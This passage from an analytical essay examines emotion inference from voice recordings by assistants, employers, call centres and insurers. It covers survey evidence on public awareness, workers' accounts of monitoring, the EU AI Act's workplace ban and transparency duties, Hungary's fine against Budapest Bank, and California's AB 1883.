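Every flow is about the parent, but the parent sends only the first two. When the inferred anger reaches the employer, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms have all changed. The parent may not mind the maker hearing the command and still have good reason to object to the rest.

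Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information that breaches existing norms is presumed unacceptable unless its defenders show that it serves the purposes of the setting better. A device maker could argue that a shorter, quieter reply to an angry parent makes the kitchen calmer. The employer would find it much harder to argue that a stress score from the kitchen serves any purpose of family life.

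The theory is less helpful where norms are unsettled. Seymour, Zhan and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* that people often idealise the home as private, safe and intimate, and that bringing in speech devices disrupts its existing norms. If households get used to devices that respond to mood, those norms may shift, and a flow of information that seems intrusive now could come to seem ordinary without anyone having justified it.

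Purpose may also deserve a place on the list. *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* describes surveys in which two groups of Americans, of 300 and 385 people, judged 56 scenarios that varied the kind of recording and the reason for using it. The reason affected their judgements, and the paper proposes purpose as a sixth parameter. Purpose could arguably fit under the terms of transmission, as in "use this only to choose a reply". Either way, if permission names the maker as recipient but gives no purpose, the maker could use the same anger label to shorten the system's answer or to time a sales offer.

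### How an inference differs from a disclosure

A person who tells a colleague "I'm exhausted" knows that the colleague knows, and can say the next day that things have improved. People usually don't know what a system has inferred from their voice and can't correct it. Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022), in *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, give the example of someone who unmutes an assistant only to ask for the weather forecast, but whose hoarse voice unintentionally reveals something else.

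Many people cannot find out whether a system has inferred their emotions. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers, nine of whom did not know whether their employers used software that infers emotion. A company can run such software on emails, calls or camera footage it already collects, without any visible change at work.

An inferred emotion is also difficult to correct. A bank customer can correct a wrong address with a letter showing the right one, but a speaker who disputes an anger label from three weeks ago has to show that they weren't angry, and there is no record of what they felt. The recording may not prove it either, because a hurried command can sound like an angry one.

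Emotion labels take up little storage. At 20 commands a day, one person would generate 7,300 labels in a year. The company can join them to other data, and the combination may reveal more than any single label. If the anger labels cluster on evenings when one particular child is home, the record contains information about a family relationship that nobody mentioned to the device. A company that also keeps the recordings can score them again whenever it gets a better model. In Nautilus' *Your voice gives away valuable personal information*, Tom Bäckström, a speech researcher at Aalto University, warns that recordings could one day be used against the people who made them.

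Chowdhary and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on privacy in emotion AI (systems that infer emotions from voices, faces, text or bodily signals). Most papers treated the input data as sensitive, but very few recognised that the inferred emotions were sensitive too. A company that followed this approach could truthfully promise to delete every recording while keeping a year of inferred emotions.

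Some of the labels will describe people who never gave consent. Kröger and colleagues note that a device can pick up relatives, friends and visitors, and that anyone can record a phone call and share it. Some of their survey participants felt safe because they did not own a smart speaker, but a friend's speaker could still record them. A bystander's voice can also distort the owner's record. If a visiting teenager shouts at the speaker and the system fails to tell the voices apart, it will attribute the anger to the owner.

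### The recipients

**Assistant makers.** The maker gets the recording first and may keep any inference to itself. Google and Amazon have both advertised assistants that adapt to tone. Amazon has also sold emotion analysis separately, in its Halo Band, a 2020 fitness wearable with a microphone for "tone of voice analysis", according to The Next Web (2026). After a public backlash, Amazon left the microphones out of the next model in 2021, and it ended the line in 2023. This suggests that people can reject such a feature when they know it is there. A tone-sensitive assistant may attract less opposition because the feature is less visible.

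404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* (2026) describes a Meta filing for a more ambitious device, which would record the wearer's voice and surroundings all day and analyse their mood. According to eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026), it would combine speech patterns with laughter, sighs, daily activities and medication times to build an emotional profile over time. The Next Web gives the example of a summary that links a happier state to the time of day when the wearer takes a medicine. Such a record is close to medical information, and the microphone would also pick up everyone the wearer talked to.

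The filing does not show that Meta is building the device. Meta filed it on 16 December 2025, and it was public by Thursday, 2 July 2026. The US patent office publishes applications on Thursdays and grants patents on Tuesdays, so Meta had probably only applied for a patent. The company told reporters that its filings are not evidence of a coming product. Separately, Meta's assistant Muse gained spoken conversation in the United States in November. *Meta's Muse gains voice and avatars in the US* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did not say what happens to the recordings. That is a reason to ask questions, but not evidence that Muse infers emotion.

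Other companies have filed similar patents. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists one from Amazon on tracking emotions through the voice, one from Nvidia on inferring them from audio, and one from Microsoft on recording body language and expressions in meetings. Companies patent many ideas they never use, so these patents show what interests them but little about what phones do today.

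The evidence that inferred emotion reaches advertisers consists mainly of patents and suspicion. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) raises the possibility in its headline. 404 Media notes that Meta makes billions of dollars from targeted advertising, but the filing's stated purpose is to tailor workouts to the wearer's mood. The Amazon patent that worried Aloufi and colleagues did cover targeting content by emotion, but a patent doesn't show that the company uses the method.

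Advertisers would have a motive to use inferred emotion even if the labels were poor. Suppose 20 per cent of all users are tired, compared with 30 per cent of those the software labels tired. If 3 per cent of tired people and 1 per cent of others buy an advertised takeaway, the advert sells to 1.4 per cent of all users and 1.6 per cent of those labelled tired. Targeting the labelled users therefore yields about 14 per cent more sales per advert, although 70 per cent of those labels are wrong. A wasted advert costs almost nothing, so the errors do little to discourage this use.

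**Call centres.** Kröger and colleagues list voice-analysis tools for call centres and for assessing job applicants among existing products. One customer service representative told Roemmich and colleagues that when the software monitoring her calls rates an employee as not "perky enough", the employee gets a message asking them to smile more. A call has two speakers, so a system that monitors the employee could also score the customer.

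**Other employers.** Tech Brew reports that emotional surveillance is reaching more white-collar jobs. Roemmich and colleagues trace the practice to surveys and interviews in the 1920s that probed workers' unspoken feelings, and report that lie detectors, including voice stress analysers, were widespread by the late 1970s. Some current systems give results to supervisors and department heads, while security programs that look for insider threats may restrict access. Researchers have also built experimental systems that suggest breaks or give feedback after meetings.

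It is hard to say how many employers use these systems. Roemmich and colleagues cite an industry estimate that half of US employers would use emotion AI to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024, but that was a forecast from an industry with products to sell.

**Insurers.** In the survey by Kröger and colleagues, 12 people mentioned discrimination by insurers and employers among their fears. The survey did not cover what insurers actually do. An insurer could be interested in a voice that stays low and quiet for a month, since it might indicate depression. If that guess were wrong, the insurer would lose little, but the customer would pay a higher premium. This is a reason to check what insurers do, but it is not evidence that they already price policies by tone of voice.

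**Health services.** Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues write that companies and clinics increasingly use emotion AI in mental healthcare, where its supporters hope it will improve diagnosis and treatment. The patient may have asked for the inference, and a clinician can check it by talking to the patient.

Recordings can also reach people whom neither the speaker nor the device's maker had in mind. Seymour and colleagues mention that police took steps to use Alexa recordings in a murder trial. The police wanted the recordings, not emotion labels, but they could request stored labels too.

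### Managing one's feelings for a machine

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term "emotional labour" for work that requires people to produce or suppress feelings, as when a flight attendant has to be warm to passengers. Workers do this to meet the employer's expectations. Roemmich and colleagues found that monitoring gives them another reason to manage their expressions, which is to keep the employer from finding out how they feel.

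One of the six interviewees who knew they were monitored was a schoolteacher. Software analysed her tone of voice and facial expressions during online lessons as part of her performance metrics. She disagreed with an automated lesson plan and did not want her employer to know, so she controlled her face and lowered her voice to avoid sounding stressed or upset. An immigration officer who was not knowingly monitored feared that such software could expose officers at his workplace who disliked certain changes but did not feel safe saying so.

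These workers rely on the boundary between felt and displayed emotion that the performance view describes. One interviewee did not mind staff surveys about mood, since employees could decide what to answer, but objected to software that inferred her mood from how she wrote or how her body reacted. Another said that even if software correctly detected happiness, it was nobody else's business.

The effort is tiring, and the customer service representative said that monitoring "drains the snot out of" her. Workers surveyed in related research expected to be anxious and distracted by trying to make the system read them favourably, and to do their jobs worse as a result, according to an article from the University of Michigan School of Information. A third of the respondents saw no benefit to themselves. The Conversation's *Emotion tracking AI on the job* quotes one person with several health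 conditions who expected that being analysed would damage the mental health that such systems are supposed to protect.

Monitoring can also make its own data less reliable. Once employees learn which tone gets a good score, the score partly measures how well they perform that tone. If measured cheerfulness rises after an employer installs the software, staff may be happier, or they may have learned which tone scores well.

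### Harm from right and wrong labels

A correct emotion label gives the recipient power over the speaker. *On manipulation by emotional AI*, a study of UK adults' views, defines manipulation as a denial of autonomy, or of the freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate. By that definition, a takeaway advert after a parent's angry command is manipulative if the advertiser picks that moment because the parent is too worn out to think the purchase over, but good timing alone does not make it so. Aslan and colleagues suggest that agents which respond to tone could guide users from one emotional state to another. This might help in games or teaching, but a salesperson could use the same technique.

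The teacher's case shows how an employer can use a correct label for discipline. Her employer used the emotion metrics to "coach" teachers who were not expressing themselves the right way, and warned that they might not be rehired. She recalled being told how to feel about her lesson plans and hearing, "This is the way you should think." More accurate software would have made this worse. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues also argue that some harms to workers would persist even if developers fixed inaccuracy and bias. Their participants expected either to conform or to refuse, for instance by quitting.

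Wrong labels cause false suspicion. A factory team leader told Roemmich and colleagues that people often take her for stoic or upset when she is happy, and she expected software to make the same mistake. A wrong label of "angry" could have serious consequences, because an employer who ignores it might face a negligence claim if the person later becomes violent, and so has a reason to act on weak evidence. Roemmich and colleagues add that anger-detection software has shown racial bias, so the suspicion would fall more often on some groups.

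A correct label can also lead to a wrong conclusion about what caused the feeling. An insurance claims adjuster pointed out that someone might be upset at work because of bad news about a relative or the cancellation of a favourite television programme. A healthcare aide described a colleague whose pregnancy had affected her mood. When the employer brought up her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients, she felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain them. The employer then told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left.

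Roemmich and colleagues' interviews include at least four accounts of consequences for someone's job, counting the ones about the teacher and the pregnant colleague. A call-centre worker described a co-worker who had to leave after refusing to sign a consent form for camera monitoring. The same worker said that a performance review based partly on emotion tracking suggested another colleague was dissatisfied, and that managers then began to doubt that colleague's suitability. Three of the four accounts are second-hand, the employers did not give their side, and only the teacher's account clearly involved the voice.

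Such accounts show that workers report serious harm, but not how common it is. The sample was small, and only people who know they are monitored can describe it. Someone who loses a promotion because of an emotion score may never learn that the score existed.

### What people know and what they accept

Kröger and colleagues surveyed 683 people in the UK in June 2020, in a sample matched by age and sex to the adult population up to age 69. After a short video about what software can infer from a voice, participants rated how aware they had been of each inference and how concerned they would be if a company made it without their knowledge. The table gives average ratings for the 349 people in one of the two survey groups, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very").

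| Inference | Examples | Awareness | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, gender, origin | 2.47 | 2.62 |
| Temporary states | Mood, tiredness, intoxication | 2.08 | 3.18 |
| Lasting traits | Health, personality | 1.60 | 3.55 |

Participants were least aware of the inferences that worried them most. Of all participants, 42.5 per cent had never considered that speech data could reveal personal information. Expertise helped only a little, and even among people with a lot of professional experience in data mining, 43 per cent of answers were "not at all" or "slightly" aware. The exact figures are uncertain because participants had to recall what they knew before the video.

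After learning about the inferences, about 41 per cent of participants were quite or very worried, and 39 per cent were slightly worried or not worried at all. Kröger and colleagues attribute the lack of worry largely to gaps in knowledge, because many unworried people said they had nothing to hide or could not see how anyone would use the information against them. Gaps in knowledge may explain less than this suggests, because some participants did not care what companies knew about them or thought convenience was worth the loss of privacy, and a person can hold either view while knowing the facts. Among people who had been at least somewhat interested in using a voice assistant, average interest fell from 3.97 to 3.20 on the five-point scale after the video. The survey did not measure whether they changed what they bought.

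People also distinguish between uses. University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 600 Americans about emotion AI in 11 settings, including job interviews, cars, social media and children's toys. Comfort was low in all of them and highest in health care. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise. Disabled people were less comfortable than others. The article says the same of minorities in general, but that category is evidently too broad to predict who will object, since people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings, with exceptions such as job interviews and public spaces.

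The health care result is the best evidence for the view that people are more comfortable with some recipients than others. In the UK survey, 61 per cent said they would be quite or very concerned if a company secretly inferred their mental health. Yet Americans were most comfortable with emotion AI in health care, where such an inference is often the purpose. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. But it fits what contextual integrity predicts, which is that people may be willing to tell a doctor things they would hide from a shop.

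Supporters of this view can cite other uses. One participant in the UK survey thought that voice analysis could alert medical services to someone in danger. The factory team leader who feared being misread also thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents with dangerous machinery. But comfort with voice analysis was low even in health care. A health service can also be an employer, as in the pregnant woman's case, and patients who accept a reading that helps a clinician treat them have not agreed to one that helps a manager assess staff.

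These findings come from the US and the UK, and research on voice assistants has the same bias. Of 85 studies with human participants in Seymour and colleagues' review, 94 per cent drew all or most participants from North America and Europe. Norms about who may comment on another person's mood vary widely, so people elsewhere may disagree about what is acceptable.

People often object to emotion inference in particular rather than to technology in general, according to research cited in *Unrequited Emotions* (2026). In several of the studies, people preferred to have control. They were more willing to report a mood themselves than to have software infer it. Participants who tried the voice-message prototype *Speejis* worried less about its emojis if a label made clear that AI had added them. But some who had concerns about another version, which coloured the sound wave by emotion, were more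 interested in seeing that analysis on messages they received.

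## Whether notice, consent and law give speakers control

People who would rather report their own mood than have software infer it need a way to refuse. A company can tell them what it is doing, ask for their consent or let them turn the inference off. Lawmakers can also forbid the inference, and have done so in some settings.

### What a speaker can refuse

Consent works best when people can withhold one piece of information and still get the service. A customer can leave an optional box on a form empty, but nobody can say "turn off the light" without some pitch, loudness and pace, so anyone who agrees to send the recording also sends their tone. Refusing emotion analysis therefore means giving up the voice service, unless the company treats words and tone separately.

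*AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a workplace bill, starts from the principle that people should not have to give up their privacy to have a job or "access goods and services". A company that accepted this principle could offer several switches that protect different things.

| Switch | What it stops | What the company could still do |
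|---|---|---|
| Delete my recordings | Scoring the same audio again later | Keep the emotion labels it has already made |
| Don't adapt replies to my tone | Changes in the assistant's manner | Score the audio in the background |
| Don't analyse my emotions | All emotion scoring, if the company keeps its word | Keep the audio and change its policy |
| Send only text | Any use of tone | Infer mood from wording and timing |

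A user who transcribes speech on their own computer can check that only text leaves it. The other three switches require trust.

Google has a developer setting for adapting to tone, and Amazon has settings for how Alexa sounds, but neither lets a customer refuse emotion analysis and still talk to the assistant.

Emotion analysis is easy to switch off when a separate SER model performs it. An audio language model has no separate emotion component to turn off, but its maker could still honestly promise not to extract, store or share an emotion label.

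### What EU law counts as emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers emotion inference. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system with "the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data.

The EU AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists voice, gait and typing rhythm among these characteristics. The data do not have to identify anyone, so the definition can cover software that scores an anonymous caller.

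Typed text is not biometric data, so software that infers annoyance from an email falls outside the definition. A provider that receives only a transcript of a spoken command probably does too, although a lawyer could argue that the transcript comes from a voice.

The definition also excludes merely detecting a raised voice or a whisper. A smart speaker that answers more loudly when the user shouts is only matching the volume, but if it apologises because it treats shouting as anger, it is inferring an emotion.

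Physical states such as pain and fatigue are also outside the definition. One program might label a low, quiet voice "tired" and another might label it "sad", but only "sad" is an emotion under the Act. The Commission warns companies that they can't avoid the rules by calling anger an "attitude". Regulators may also need to watch for companies that label sadness as tiredness.

### Staff and customers on the same call

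Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban to concerns about the weak scientific basis of such systems and the power that employers and schools have over the people they would monitor.

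The Commission reads "workplace" to include virtual workspaces and recruitment, and it reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices but not general monitoring for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not fraud or damage to property. As Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), fines for banned practices can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

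CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission considers it illegal for a call centre to track its employees' emotions by voice, but that the ban does not cover tracking customers' emotions. The Commission's 2026 draft classifies customer tracking as high-risk under the Act, whether the company uses it to measure satisfaction or to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human agent.

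However, UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* points out that a typical analytics system listens to both the customer and the employee on a call. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that monitor customers should make sure they do not track employees. A company could do this by recording the two voices on separate channels and analysing only the customer's.

Even then, the customer's score can affect the employee, for example if a manager ranks staff by how often their callers sound angry. The ban appears not to apply, because the software would not be inferring employees' emotions. The ranking might still fall under the Act's separate high-risk rules on managing workers.

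The Commission also allows employers to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not go to the human resources department, according to Human Resources Director's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. A new agent could therefore practise sounding calm with software that scores each attempt, but a manager could not use the scores to decide whether the agent passes probation.

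### Notice now, other duties later

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that lawfully use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must be clear, accessible to disabled people and available no later than the first exposure. It can be a spoken message, a sign or an icon. The duty also applies when a company analyses stored recordings. Police can be exempt when the law permits them to use such systems to investigate crime.

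The notice need not explain why the organisation is inferring emotions, although data protection law may separately require an explanation. A caller could therefore learn from the notice that software will analyse their emotions, but not whether the result will be used to shorten their wait or to time a sales offer. The Commission adds that giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful use legal.

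The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so a family with a tone-sensitive smart speaker doesn't have to warn its guests. The company that runs the service is arguably a deployer, because it operates the system on its own servers. If it counted only as the provider, nobody would have to give guests this notice.

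High-risk systems will also have to meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Companies originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the duty to inform kept its original date. The workplace ban also remains in force.

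| Use of voice software | Treatment under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An employer scores staff for anger | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Since 2 February 2025 |
| A call centre scores customers for anger | Must inform them | Since 2 August 2026 |
| A call centre scores customers for anger | Must also meet high-risk requirements | From 2 December 2027 |
| A car detects that its driver is drowsy | Not emotion recognition | Not applicable |

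For 16 months, callers have a right to know about emotion software that does not yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements. This notice is of limited use to callers who cannot tell whether the software works and have no other way to reach their bank.

### Models that respond to tone without naming an emotion

The Act does not explicitly address whether an audio language model counts as an emotion recognition system if it responds to tone without naming an emotion, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

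The first argument against classing a general assistant as an emotion recognition system is based on its purpose. Under the Act, purpose means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general assistant is meant to answer questions and carry out tasks. It may respond to loudness or speed, as people do, even if nobody designed it to classify feelings. If every model that retained some information about tone were an emotion recognition system, nearly all software that processes raw speech might qualify, including transcribers.

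The definition covers inferring an emotion and does not require the system to display the result, so a system that keeps the result hidden arguably falls within it. Under the Commission's draft, a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the readings. Under the same draft, AI companions could also be high-risk if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice calls.

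Advertising strengthens this second reading. Google promoted Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as better at adjusting to a user's frustration or confusion, and a model has to infer frustration in some form to adjust to it. The European Commission adds, in the general part of the draft, that a system presented as suitable for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding such a use in the terms of service is not enough if the product's marketing promotes it.

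The second reading is stronger when a product's maker advertises that it is sensitive to mood. When a model's maker makes no such claim, the draft's rule on general-purpose systems still suggests that the model is included, but including it stretches a definition that depends on purpose. Companies could also respond by advertising the feature less, so users would know less about it.

The answer matters most at work, because if a tone-sensitive assistant is an emotion recognition system, an employer that gives it to staff might break the ban, even if no manager ever sees an emotion score. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also detects mood. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. EU AI Regulation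 Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### The bank that ranked callers by anger

Regulators used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against emotion analysis before the AI Act existed. The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest". An organisation that relies on legitimate interest must weigh it against the rights of the people concerned, who can object.

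Budapest Bank relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for analysing callers' emotions. The European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how the bank recorded every customer service call and, each night, used software to search the new recordings for keywords and estimate the callers' emotional states. The software then listed callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the list to choose whom to call back, and the bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

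Budapest Bank told customers nothing about the emotion analysis and had no technical means of letting them object. The bank had concluded in its own impact assessment that the processing posed a high risk to their rights, but it had not put the safeguards it listed into practice. Hungary's data protection authority learned of the practice during another case and opened an investigation in 2021. According to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), the investigation covered more than three years of calls.

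On 8 February 2022 the authority found that the bank had broken GDPR rules, including those on legal basis, purpose, transparency and the right to object. It fined the bank 250 million forints, about 650,000 euros, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. A 2025 review by CMS still listed this as Hungary's largest GDPR fine.

CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* reports that the bank also used the software's results to rate the quality of its employees' work. The authority required a separate balancing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position, a concern the AI Act later reflected.

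The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when an organisation uses them to identify someone, and the bank already knew who was calling. This makes the decision easier to apply to other companies, since a regulator does not have to prove that an emotion score is biometric. But it also means the decision did not rule out emotion analysis altogether. A bank that informed callers, let them object and limited the risks might have a better case.

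Budapest Bank's customers could not have objected to the list of angry callers because they did not know it existed, and the authority found it by chance.

### Voiceprints, lie detection and mood in US law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, one of the best-known US laws on biometric data, requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect a voiceprint. It also protects information derived from a voiceprint if that information is used to identify someone.

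An emotion score on its own probably does not qualify, because an arousal score of 0.8 could belong to millions of people. But to produce the score, a device may store a profile of one person's usual pitch and voice quality and detect departures from it. That profile might distinguish the person from others in the household, so a lawsuit over emotion analysis would have a better chance if it focused on the profile.

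Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* describes nine related lawsuits that Illinois voice professionals filed in May 2026. The plaintiffs allege that companies derived voiceprints from public recordings to develop AI systems without the notice and release that the law requires. The allegations remain unproven and do not concern emotion, but one issue is whether a company's representation of a voice could identify the speaker. A ruling on that issue could affect emotion software that stores similar representations.

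California's older rule, Section 637.3 of the Penal Code, requires a person's prior written consent before anyone uses voice stress patterns to judge whether that person is telling the truth. An insurer that scored callers for deception would need this consent, but the rule does not cover a smart speaker that scores a command as irritable. Both systems could use the same measurements, such as a rise in pitch, but the rule applies only when a company uses them to judge truthfulness.

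California went further on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data about activity in their nervous systems (Santiago, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, 2026). It covers private companies, public bodies and labour contractors, but exempts some federally regulated work in defence, space and aircraft development.

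The California law appears broader than the EU's workplace ban in one respect. It defines surveillance tools to include systems that collect communications and behaviour as well as biometrics, so it may cover software that infers mood from employees' emails. But it protects people only as employees, not as customers or at home. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, new state laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, which would be 2027.

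The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases, with penalties of up to 500 dollars per violation. How much this deters employers depends partly on what counts as one violation. Suppose a call centre scores 200 employees who each take 40 calls a day. The maximum penalty is 100,000 dollars if each employee counts as one violation, but 4 million dollars for a single day if each scored call does. Courts can also award punitive damages and order an employer to stop.

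Newsom signed a related law on the same day, Senate Bill 947, which prevents employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on an automated system's output. That would give a worker some protection if an employer obtained an emotion score despite the ban, or if a system inferred something other than emotion from the worker's voice.

### The dispute over bans

Supporters of bans argue that consent means little when one party controls the other's income or education. EPIC, a US privacy group, told the Dutch data protection authority that emotion recognition lets employers and schools run mass surveillance with unproven technology. The EU's data protection bodies had earlier called inferring people's emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it prohibited, except for some health and research uses.

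Voluntary schemes at work are also weak because refusing to take part can reveal information. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 employees are severely stressed, and the company offers an optional voice check. If 80 of the other 90 take part and none of the stressed employees do, half of the 20 who refuse are stressed. Knowing that someone refused would then raise an employer's estimate of the chance that they are severely stressed from 10 per cent, the overall rate, to 50 per cent, even though the software has not analysed their voice. Unlike an individual right to refuse, a ban on the check would prevent this inference.

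The main drawback of a ban is that it also stops uses that people want. An employee with a history of burnout might welcome a warning that their voice has changed, but the Commission's medical exception does not cover general wellbeing checks. An autistic employee might want software that signals when a colleague sounds annoyed. This software would infer the colleague's emotion at work, so it could also be illegal unless the medical exception applied. The colleague may have good reason to object, so this is a conflict between two people's interests as well as a question of personal choice.

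The objection is weaker against the EU's ban than against a general one. A crisis line could still look for distress in callers' voices, because callers are not its employees. A patient could still use a certified medical device, and a person could use a mood-tracking app for private purposes. The uses most at risk are those that an employer or school would supply, which are also the hardest to refuse.

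Business groups object to the restrictions. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) describes AB 1883 as "severely restraining" safety and management tools, including productivity monitoring. That seems exaggerated if Santiago is right that the law targets only emotional states and neural data and leaves other safety monitoring alone. But the official digest in California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (2026) says the law restricts these uses "among other things", so employers have some reason to be unsure what else it covers.

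By contrast, Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called California's new AI labor laws a breakthrough because employers' electronic monitoring had "literally no rules of the road" (interview in Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

Neither the EU's workplace ban nor California's new law stops a company from inferring emotions from commands spoken at home. The case for a ban is weaker at home, where people can usually buy a different device or use a wall switch. They would have fewer alternatives if every major assistant analysed tone, and people who depend on speech to control their homes already have fewer. Lawmakers could protect them by requiring companies to offer the same voice service without emotion analysis. Anyone could then refuse the analysis without giving up voice control, and other customers could keep the feature.
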